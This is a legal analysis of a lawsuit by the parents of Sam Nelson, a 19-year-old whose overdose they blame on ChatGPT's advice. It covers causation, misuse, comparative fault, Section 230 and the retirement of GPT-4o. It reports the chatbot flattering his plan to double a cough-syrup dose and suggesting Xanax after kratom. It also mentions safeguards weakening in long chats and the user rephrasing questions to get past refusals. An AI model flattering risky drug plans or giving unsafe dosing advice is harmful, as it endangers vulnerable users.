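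A more convincing alternative would have been to keep the memory feature but make ChatGPT more cautious with users whose saved notes mentioned a drug problem. OpenAI announced something similar, called safety summaries, two days after the parents sued. The change would probably have cost little compared with building GPT-4o, although a more cautious system would sometimes misjudge people and refuse them useful information.

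OpenAI's best defence is that memory and a friendly tone help a huge number of people with ordinary tasks. That is true, but the parents can accept it and still argue that ChatGPT should behave differently with someone it has recorded as having a severe drug problem. Flattery is harder to defend, because it is difficult to name a benefit that users get from enthusiastic approval of a plan to get high on cough syrup, and because OpenAI had withdrawn an update for being too flattering.

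### Failure to warn

A product with a reasonable design can still be defective if the company did not warn people about its dangers, so the parents claim failure to warn separately. Their lawyers do the same elsewhere. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists design defect and failure to warn as separate claims, under both strict liability and negligence.

Under strict liability, the parents must show that the danger was known or knowable when OpenAI distributed the product, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the death. For negligence, they must show that a reasonably careful company would have warned of the danger.

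The parents have a better case if they argue that OpenAI failed to warn Nelson about the dangers of ChatGPT itself, rather than about mixing drugs. OpenAI can produce the warnings about mixing drugs in his own chats, including the one on his last night. But it could have told users that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations, and it wrote about this only in August 2025, after Nelson's death. It could also have told them how badly GPT-4o did on its test of health conversations. OpenAI published that test in May 2025, less than three weeks before he died, but few ordinary users read technical results. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes gives users little idea of either problem.

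Nelson tended to brush warnings aside, so OpenAI could argue that one more would have changed nothing. The parents could reply that the warnings he ignored were about drugs, and that a warning about the reliability of ChatGPT, which he trusted, might have worked differently. That seems plausible for someone who thought ChatGPT had to be right, but nobody can know whether it would have.

### Turner-Scott's appeal to Congress

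Turner-Scott has since taken her case to Congress. NDTV reported on 18 September 2026 that she was asking lawmakers who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice, and that she said her son had trusted ChatGPT like a friend. The same day, Mathrubhumi described her appeal as testimony. Neither outlet named a committee or gave a hearing date, and NDTV's wording could also describe a written appeal.

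Nelson's mother's description of his trust in ChatGPT supports the allegation about its human-like manner, and she was in a good position to observe that trust. Her reported claim that ChatGPT assured him the drug combination was safe is riskier for the lawsuit, because she claims more than the log of his last night shows. If she testifies at trial, OpenAI's lawyers could ask her to explain the difference.

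## Who is responsible: causation, misuse and OpenAI's defences in court

OpenAI's legal defence in the Nelson case is not yet public. The company has told reporters that the version of ChatGPT Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, but neither point would be a complete defence in court. The best guide to what OpenAI will argue is the answer it filed in November 2025 to the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide.

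OpenAI is not known to have raised any of the Raine defences against Nelson's parents, so applying them to his case is a guess, though a fairly safe one, because both suits are in San Francisco and concern GPT-4o. In a memorandum published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), two of the groups that now represent Nelson's parents also predicted that OpenAI would use the same defences in eight earlier suits.

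### What OpenAI argued in the Raine case

OpenAI and Altman began with a general denial and then listed fallback defences. According to Particle.news, these include lack of causation, misuse, comparative fault (the user's own share of the blame) and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content.

On causation, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also cited his messages saying he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI denied responsibility partly because Raine allegedly had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT.

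In its filing, OpenAI blamed the harm "in whole or in part" on Raine's "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its terms, OpenAI prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as a "sole source of truth or factual information". The terms also prohibited bypassing safeguards, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, a repost of a news report. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting the boy for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

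The words "in whole or in part" mean that OpenAI pays nothing if jurors blame the user entirely, and less if they blame him partly.

OpenAI's causation defence is harder to make in the Nelson case than in the Raine case. Courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and a death. Raine meant to die, while Nelson was trying to stay alive. But Nelson was 19 when he died, and jurors will hold an adult more responsible for his choices than a 16-year-old like Raine.

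### Whether the advice caused the death

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a boy who drowned on a lake trip, the state's Supreme Court told judges to stop using an older jury instruction about "proximate cause" because it thought the instruction led jurors to look for the last or nearest cause of the harm. The ruling helps Nelson's parents because the last cause was his own decision to take the drugs.

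However, conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. For the final conversation, the parents therefore have to show that their son would probably have survived without the Xanax, and that without ChatGPT's answer he probably would not have taken it, or not in the same way.

The first point is a question for toxicologists. The report on Nelson's death attributed it to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which helps the parents because it doesn't blame the alcohol and kratom alone. But press accounts don't give the level of Xanax in his blood. If he took far more than ChatGPT suggested, OpenAI can argue that he chose the amount himself. If the alcohol and kratom would have killed him without the Xanax, the advice about Xanax didn't cause his death.

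On the second point, OpenAI has a strong case. ChatGPT told Nelson to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. According to SFGATE, the toxicology report put his blood alcohol at 0.125, more than one and a half times California's limit for driving. Either he had already been drinking, in which case ChatGPT's advice was not to take the Xanax, or he drank afterwards and ignored the advice. He had the Xanax before he asked, had been using drugs heavily for months, and had disregarded a refusal in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that ChatGPT's advice did not cause his death because he did the opposite of what it told him.

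They could add that ChatGPT's advice may have been about the wrong drug, because Nelson told it he had taken kratom when he may have taken the much stronger 7-OH.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because Nelson opened the conversation by asking about consuming 7-OH, and ChatGPT could have asked which product he meant. It may also be hard to tell from his blood which product he took. The body converts some of the main compound in ordinary kratom into 7-OH, so finding 7-OH in his blood would not by itself show that he had taken the stronger product.

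The alcohol is a bigger problem for the parents' case. SFGATE says that Nelson "did not follow ChatGPT's advice", while Tech Justice Law says in its press release that he died "after he followed medical advice from ChatGPT". Both descriptions are incomplete. He apparently took the drug ChatGPT suggested, for the symptom he had asked about, but without meeting the condition it had set.

The parents can answer that the condition was a poor safeguard for this user. ChatGPT put it in a long message, sent after midnight to someone who had just taken a lot of kratom and whose account held a note of a "severe" drug problem. It didn't ask whether he had been drinking, though an alcohol warning is least likely to work on someone who is already drunk. A pharmacist who knew all this and still named an amount would have trouble blaming the customer for everything that followed.

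They can also dispute the claim that Nelson would have taken Xanax anyway. During the long chat on his account on 17 May, ChatGPT said that Xanax could reduce nausea from kratom. Two weeks later, on his last night, he asked whether that was true "in small amounts", so the idea may have come from ChatGPT. His question also suggests that he was undecided and that a firm no might have stopped him. The refusal in 2023 is a poor guide to how he would have responded, because it gave him no information. A reply that told him not to take the Xanax, asked about alcohol and told him when to call an ambulance would have given him a reason to stop.

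The parents also have a broader theory that doesn't depend on the last message. According to CBS News, they claim their son would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming. On this theory, a year of encouragement made his drug use heavier and gave him a false sense of safety, so he was in far more danger by the time he typed his last question. ChatGPT's praise for his plan to double his cough syrup is good evidence for this theory.

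Nelson was anxious and depressed, and he was asking how to get a strong high from kratom when ChatGPT was still refusing to help. OpenAI could argue, as it did about Raine, that his problems came before the chatbot's influence. It would be very hard to separate that influence from the effects of his friends, his illness and the drugs.

Jurors could reasonably decide either way, but the test is easy enough to meet that the parents have a good chance. ChatGPT named a drug that helped kill their son, in answer to a question about whether to take it. The alcohol probably helps OpenAI more as a reason to reduce damages than as a complete defence.

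### Misuse and the terms of use

Misuse rarely defeats a product claim completely. Broadly, a complete defence requires the company to show that the user did something it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this alone caused the harm. Foreseeable misuse only increases the user's share of the blame.

OpenAI would have plenty of material for a misuse defence. SFGATE, which is not sympathetic to OpenAI, says the logs show Nelson "manipulating OpenAI's rules" to get answers. OpenAI could also cite its ban on illicit uses and its term against bypassing its safeguards.

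A written ban is a problem for OpenAI because it is also evidence that the company foresaw the prohibited use. A company that prohibits a use, trains its model to refuse it and publishes guidance on how the model should discuss drugs can hardly say that it never imagined a student asking about them. People often rephrase questions, and changing "high dose" to "moderate amount" is very different from hacking. The change is not clearly a trick either, since the two questions should have different answers.

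The misuse defence is weaker still for the final conversation. As far as the public excerpts show, Nelson disguised nothing that night. He said what he had taken, described a symptom and asked whether another drug would help. If OpenAI relies on misuse there, it will have to argue that the question itself was misuse.

The contract terms are unlikely to end the case either. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to escape strict liability for injuries from a defective car. OpenAI's terms may help it more against the negligence claims, and they support its argument that it warned Nelson not to rely on ChatGPT alone. OpenAI's point against the Raines that users under 18 need parental consent would hardly matter here. Nelson was probably 17 when he first used ChatGPT, judging by the ages SFGATE gives, but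 his parents knew he was using it, and he was 18 when he asked his first reported question about drugs.

### How a jury would divide the blame

If the case reaches a verdict, comparative fault may matter more than any other defence. California uses the "pure" form of the rule, which its Supreme Court adopted in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). Jurors assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and an injured person's own share reduces the damages but doesn't eliminate them, however large it is. In some other states, an injured person who is mostly to blame gets nothing.

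The court extended the rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A driver died when he was thrown from his car after a crash, and his family blamed a faulty door latch. The manufacturer had evidence that he was drunk and was not wearing his seat belt. The court decided that jurors could weigh a victim's carelessness against a defect in the product. Nelson's drinking could therefore reduce his parents' damages even if they prove that ChatGPT was defective.

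As a hypothetical example, suppose jurors value the parents' loss at $10 million, with $2 million for financial losses and $8 million for the loss of their son's love and company. Suppose they also assign 60% of the blame to Nelson, 30% to OpenAI and 10% to whoever sold him the Xanax.

Nelson's share of the fault would reduce the financial damages to $800,000. OpenAI could have to pay all of that, including the seller's portion, if the seller has no money or cannot be found. For the other $8 million, Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, limits each defendant to its own percentage, so OpenAI would owe 30%, or $2.4 million, bringing its total to $3.2 million. If the jurors had instead put 90% of the fault on Nelson and 10% on OpenAI, the company would still owe $1 million.

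The parents would have to seek punitive damages through the survival action, on their son's behalf. They would also have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for their other claims.

This rule fits how Turner-Scott described the death before she sued. She told SFGATE that she understood it was her son's choice to take the drugs, but she believed ChatGPT was a major contributor. OpenAI's lawyers would no doubt quote the first part to a jury. She concedes less there than it may seem, because OpenAI could still owe a large sum even if her son was mostly responsible for his own death.

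OpenAI might also try to shift a share of the blame to other people, such as whoever sold the drugs. Blaming the family would be difficult and would look terrible, because Turner-Scott had taken her son to a clinic the day before he died.

### Section 230, free speech and whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI's other likely defences would end some or all of the claims before jurors heard about the alcohol.

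Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over a stranger's post. OpenAI's best argument under this law is that ChatGPT learned what it knows from other people's writing and produces text only when a user asks, much as a search engine summarises web pages. The logs offer some support for this, because ChatGPT's advice on cough syrup referred to "plateaus", which SFGATE describes as a term Reddit users often apply to levels of intoxication.

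But Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it is responsible for creating, even in part. ChatGPT wrote the answer about Nelson's nausea that night using details he had supplied, and OpenAI built and ran the system. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the law's protection for much the same reason, although the court did not decide the point. Section 230 therefore looks like one of OpenAI's weaker defences.

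A free speech defence is more plausible. Particle.news did not list it among the defences in OpenAI's answer to the Raine suit, so there is less evidence that OpenAI would use it here, but other chatbot makers have. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, raised it when Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company comparing her suit to failed ones over music, films and video games.

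An older case, *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), would help OpenAI more. Two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court, applying California law, refused to hold the publisher liable. It said that the ideas in a book are not a product and that publishers have no general duty to check their authors' facts. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's wrong statement about what is safe to swallow should not create liability either.

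One answer is that an encyclopedia gives every reader the same page, while ChatGPT was replying to one person about his own body and had a record of his drug problem. The court in the mushroom case also suggested in passing that software might count as a product when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold in 2025 that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She also let the product claims go ahead because they focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This is probably why Nelson's parents have built their case around such features. But the ruling doesn't bind a judge in San Francisco, and it came at an early stage, when judges take a plaintiff's allegations as true.

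Courts in California have differed on whether to treat social media platforms as products. According to National Law Review, a state judge threw out a negligent design claim in *Jacobs v. Meta* in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in northern California, in other litigation that year, looked at each feature separately. OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases call ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agrees, the parents would lose the two strict liability claims, and perhaps the negligent design claim too. They would still have claims that do not depend on ChatGPT being a product, such as the unlicensed practice of medicine.

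Vincent Joralemon, who directs a law and policy centre at Berkeley, told SFGATE in January 2026 that courts were increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. He also said that nobody had yet won a "clean plaintiff victory" against an AI company for harming its customers.

Law360 reported an argument from the Florida State University case that OpenAI had no duty to warn. That argument doesn't fit the Nelson case well, because the person in danger was the user himself, and he was telling ChatGPT what he was taking.

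### The law against blaming the AI

The parents also rely on California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026. It stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PPC Land cites the law as section 1741.46(b), with two digits swapped.

Maggy Krell, the state assemblywoman who wrote the bill, said it would ensure accountability after cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Air Canada has already tried to blame its chatbot. When the chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that it was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline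 pay.

The law expressly lets defendants argue causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, which limits how much it helps Nelson's parents. Business groups had objected that an early version might stop companies from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system, and the legislature amended the bill in September 2025. OpenAI used these same arguments against the Raines and can still use all of them.

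OpenAI's lawyers could not argue, as a defence in its own right, that nobody at the company wrote the advice about Xanax and that a neural network produced it by itself. They could still offer evidence that the answer was unforeseeable, and a judge may find it hard to separate the two arguments.

It is also uncertain whether the law applies to a death in May 2025. Its text does not mention earlier events, and provisions of California's Civil Code are not retroactive unless expressly declared to be. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply Proposition 51 to claims that had arisen before voters passed it. OpenAI could argue that removing a defence changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2025, which is the kind of change the court refused to make in *Evangelatos*.

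The parents could reply that the section regulates what a defendant "may not assert" in an action, so a judge could treat it as a rule about how to conduct a lawsuit that applies to theirs, which they filed in 2026. They could also argue that the section changed nothing, because California courts can apply a law to past events if it only clarifies what the law already was. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the bill as "making clear" where responsibility lies, and says there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this defence.

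The second reply is better, but it also shows that little is at stake. If no defendant had ever won by blaming the AI, the parents don't need a new law to defeat that defence. None of the reports on OpenAI's answer in Raine mention the company trying it.

### Where the case stands

The coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco are formally called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) puts similar cases from different California counties before one judge for pretrial proceedings and trial. The cases remain separate, so each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative and what the loss was worth.

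Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs asked for coordination in November 2025. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of the woman killed in the Connecticut murder-suicide, opposed it. The Raines had sued first and already had OpenAI's answer, so they may have feared losing time. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 cases and paused them until a coordination judge took over. The state's Judicial Council then approved the arrangement, initially for 10 actions, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026).

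Nelson's parents sued three months after Murphy's order, so their case was not among the 12. No public document confirms that it has joined since. It probably has or will, because other plaintiffs who sued after the order have taken steps to join or are expected to. Paul Hebert, who says ChatGPT harmed him psychologically, sued six days before Nelson's parents and filed his case as related to the coordinated ones, as Tech Observer reported. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits and said it expected them to join.

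But joining isn't automatic. In February, Murphy left out one woman's case because her lawyers had only put it on an emailed list and had not shown they gave proper notice. OpenAI or another party could also object that an accidental overdose does not belong with cases about suicide and delusions. That objection would probably fail because four of the five features Nelson's parents blame were also complaints in the original request for coordination: memory, human-like manners, flattery and a push for longer conversations.

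Coordination has advantages for both sides. The parents would share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's internal documents with dozens of other families. OpenAI would get a single decision on whether ChatGPT is a product and whether Section 230 applies, and a win on either point could weaken every case. By early December 2026, no ruling on those questions had been reported in the coordinated cases, and no trial date had been reported for the Nelson suit.

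## Whether withdrawing the old version answers the complaint

Withdrawing the version of ChatGPT that Nelson used would help OpenAI little in court. His parents are suing over his death in May 2025, and a company can still be liable for harm a product caused before it was withdrawn. The withdrawal matters more to people reading about the case, who may wonder whether ChatGPT would give someone else the same answers today. It also affects the orders the parents want from the court, because those concern the future.

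### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model from its release in May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in late April 2025, as Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* also notes, but this only returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 about ten weeks after Nelson died. Some users had grown attached to the old model's people-pleasing style and objected strongly, so OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

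If OpenAI meant GPT-4o, its statement of 12 May was accurate about ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *New OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny* reports, more specifically, that OpenAI said it retired the version in February. That would suggest the version was GPT-4o, but the article paraphrases OpenAI rather than quoting it.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page from spring 2026, told developers that they could still use GPT-4o through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. ChatGPT's voice and image features also used a "similar base model", though OpenAI considers those different models. The API doesn't include ChatGPT's memory, so it would not reproduce Nelson's chats exactly, but people could still use it to ask GPT-4o about drugs after the model was retired from ChatGPT.

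When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January, it explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative skills that GPT-4o's fans wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention safety. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* reports that the company retired the model "after complaints about sycophantic behaviour". The complaints did come first, but OpenAI did not give them as a reason. The announcement also came a few weeks after SFGATE's investigation, though nothing public connects the two.

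### How the old and new models score

The best public evidence that newer versions answer differently comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model has to answer the user's last message in each of 5,000 realistic conversations.

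Physicians wrote a checklist for every conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the answer would mislead the user, as TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench* explains. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, determines which criteria the answer meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

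Suppose a checklist for a question like Nelson's last one gave 10 points for urging the user to get medical help, 7 for asking about alcohol and 3 for plain language, and subtracted 8 for suggesting another sedative. A plainly written answer that asked about alcohol but still suggested the sedative would earn 2 points out of 20, or 10%. Without the question about alcohol, it would score −5.

The "hard" conversations, on which GPT-4o scored 0%, are a set of 1,000 especially difficult cases. Reported scores don't go below zero, so 0% means that GPT-4o's penalties at least cancelled out its points, not that every answer was useless.

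The first three rows below come from a chart OpenAI published with GPT-5. The rest come from two OpenAI safety reports on newer models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now also adjusts for length. On the full test, it subtracts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers.

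| Model | Full set, unadjusted (%) | Hard set, unadjusted (%) | Full set, adjusted | Hard set, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 54.3 | 25.5 | – | – |
| gpt-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5, tested again in 2026 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 57.7 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 31.1 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 |

The fairest comparison is with gpt-5-main, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as GPT-4o's successor. The improvement is large, but nearly all of it had arrived by August 2025. Since then, unadjusted scores have fallen as answers have become shorter, and adjusted scores have hardly moved. OpenAI thinks the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where it can no longer reliably separate the best models. The company now prefers HealthBench Professional, on which adjusted scores rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 64.7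 for GPT-6 Astra, but that test is about clinicians' questions. Astra is recent but not the newest model, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026.

OpenAI's narrower result for high-stakes situations is more relevant to Nelson. The company reported that GPT-4o made errors 20.6% of the time on criteria that at least two physicians had validated, compared with 1.8% for gpt-5-main and 0.4% for gpt-5-thinking. If this carries over to real conversations, a newer ChatGPT would be much more likely to recognise that someone in Nelson's condition needed help.

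OpenAI makes similar claims about the model it gives free users. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. It also reported that the model was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing context, which ChatGPT failed to do on Nelson's last night.

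Today's ChatGPT may therefore not answer as it did in Nelson's logs, but the scores are much weaker evidence that it would have kept him safe. OpenAI designed HealthBench and graded its own models on it. The test also grades a single reply, whereas Nelson's trouble built up over months of chats with a system that retained information about him. An outside study cited by EMARKETER found that ChatGPT Health failed to recommend going to the hospital in more than half of the cases that warranted it.

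### What can outlast a model

ChatGPT's memory is separate from the model, so a newer model can receive the same notes. It might respond cautiously to a note about a severe drug problem, but retiring the old model doesn't guarantee that.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved users' existing chats to newer models. If Nelson had lived and reopened the ten-hour chat of 17 May, a newer model would have continued a conversation full of GPT-4o's reassurances. It might have corrected them, but HealthBench doesn't test whether a model corrects an earlier model's reassurances.

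The commercial pressure also remains. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because customers liked its conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. In the same announcement, it promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals" and overly cautious or preachy answers.

None of this means the new models will encourage drug use. A chatbot can be friendly and still refuse, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. But a company that wants fewer refusals has to keep deciding which ones are unnecessary, and Nelson would probably have said that the refusal he got in 2023 was unnecessary.

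### What retirement does to the orders the parents want

Retiring GPT-4o does not affect the parents' claim for damages, but it could weaken their request for court orders. Judges grant injunctions mainly to prevent future harm. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a California appeals court rejected a request for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law because the plaintiff had not shown that the alleged misconduct was likely to happen again. OpenAI could make the same argument about GPT-4o.

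Withdrawing the old version would be a weaker answer to the demands about refusals and medical crises, which apply to whatever model ChatGPT uses. But the parents would need evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now, since chats from 2025 can't establish that. They would also need current evidence to support a pause on ChatGPT Health, which didn't exist when Nelson died.

The parents demand that OpenAI destroy GPT-4o, which it had already retired from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK, which reports the demand, doesn't give their reason, but the model's history suggests they may want to stop OpenAI from bringing it back. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and OpenAI can keep the file after retiring the model and offer it again, as it did in August 2025. Destroying every copy would prevent that and would also end access through the API.

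In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, because the company had misled people about how it used the photos. That case was about how the company got its material, whereas Nelson's parents object to what GPT-4o told their son. A judge could address their complaint by forbidding OpenAI to offer the model to the public, a much smaller step than destroying it.

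Destroying the model too early could also hurt the parents' own case. Their experts may want to test it, and other families suing over it may need it too. A court would probably make OpenAI preserve it until those cases are over.

### Whether jurors could hear about later improvements

If OpenAI has made ChatGPT safer since Nelson died, his parents will want to argue that it could have done so earlier. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, limits this argument. When a precaution taken after an event would have made the event less likely if taken earlier, evidence of it is "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct". The idea is that a shopkeeper who mends a broken stair after a customer falls shouldn't have the repair used against him.

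However, the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). A passenger was badly injured when an off-road vehicle fell into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium alloy gear box. Jurors heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and they awarded him $700,000.

The court upheld the verdict, partly because strict liability doesn't require proof of negligence or culpable conduct, the two things section 1151 mentions. The court also thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a fault in place just to keep evidence out of one trial. That reasoning fits OpenAI well, since it has hundreds of millions of users. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co* (1984), the Supreme Court of California extended the exception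 to warnings added after an accident, which could help the parents' strict liability claim for failure to warn.

The parents are better off in state court on this point. Federal courts have excluded such evidence in strict liability cases since a 1997 amendment, as *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* explains.

Nelson's parents are suing for both strict liability and negligence, so jurors might hear about a later safeguard but have to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, which is hard to do. If the judge rules that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims will fail and the exception will no longer apply. The parents could still try to use the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting an OpenAI witness who testified that nothing safer was possible.

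Retiring GPT-4o may not prove much. Justice William Clark, who dissented in *Ault*, pointed out that companies often change products to save money or improve sales, and worried that jurors would mistake such changes for confessions. OpenAI could make that argument, since it said that hardly anyone was still using GPT-4o. But the argument would undercut its press statement, because retiring the model for commercial reasons is poor evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem. If OpenAI instead retired it because it was unsafe, the parents can present that to jurors on the strict liability claims.

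The parents may not need the later changes. Section 1151 protects only measures taken after the event, so it doesn't cover the April 2025 withdrawal of the flattering update or the release that month of o3, a slower model for paying users. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 scored 59.8% on the full HealthBench set and made errors in 3.4% of high-stakes situations, about a sixth of GPT-4o's rate. OpenAI could reply that o3 was too slow or expensive to be everyone's standard model, but it would be hard to argue that the company had no safer way of answering health questions when Nelson died.

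## Whether "not a substitute for medical care" fits how ChatGPT is offered

OpenAI told reporters in May that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", which applies to the current product as well as the model Nelson was using. This is true as a statement about what a chatbot can do, and Nelson's parents would hardly disagree. They object that ChatGPT acted as a substitute with their son, and that OpenAI keeps encouraging people to bring it their health problems.

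### Why OpenAI wants people to ask about health

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI over medical advice that he says nearly killed him. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that people looked up their symptoms online long before ChatGPT existed. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he said AI can improve on an ordinary search by helping people "find clearer answers, organize their questions and prepare for conversations with medical professionals". The realistic alternative to ChatGPT is often a search engine or a forum rather than a doctor. Nelson had also tried searching, and in his first reported question about drugs, he told ChatGPT that he could find little information online.

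OpenAI also argues that many people can't easily reach a doctor. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. It also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. A clinic open during those hours from Monday to Friday is closed for 73% of the week, so the share would be about the same if people asked at random times. Still, many people ask when clinics are closed, as Nelson did when he asked about Xanax at 12:21 a.m.

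OpenAI's best example is Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother suddenly lost vision in Indonesia. The family blamed tiredness. ChatGPT warned Santoso that it could be a hypertensive crisis and possibly a stroke, and her mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose the story, but it shows ChatGPT warning of a possible medical emergency, which is what Nelson needed it to do.

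OpenAI's terms are consistent with this modest role. Under these terms, its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and ChatGPT's answers should not replace professional advice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as a tool "to support, not replace, medical care". The company also told Axios, for the article *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, that its GPT-5 models are more likely than older ones to ask follow-up questions, hedge, and refer people to professionals.

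None of this is unreasonable. A tool can be very useful for health questions without being a doctor, and having ChatGPT refuse all of them would probably do more harm than good.

### How OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for health

But OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for much more than preparing for an appointment. Its January report also gives a favorable account of how Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, used it. ChatGPT checked whether some over-the-counter products he planned to take were safe for him to combine with his medications, and flagged kidney risks and possible interactions.

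Nelson asked the same kind of question on his last night. The two cases are not equivalent, because Kaplan had specialists and a prescription, while Nelson was trying to rescue a high. But a company that advertises drug interaction checks should expect a student to ask about kratom and Xanax.

The disclaimer also looks weak given how many people ask ChatGPT health questions. OpenAI reported in January that more than 40 million people did so every day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million, did so every week. By July it was claiming more than 300 million a week, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Rolls Out to Everyone While OpenAI Stares Down Major Lawsuits*.

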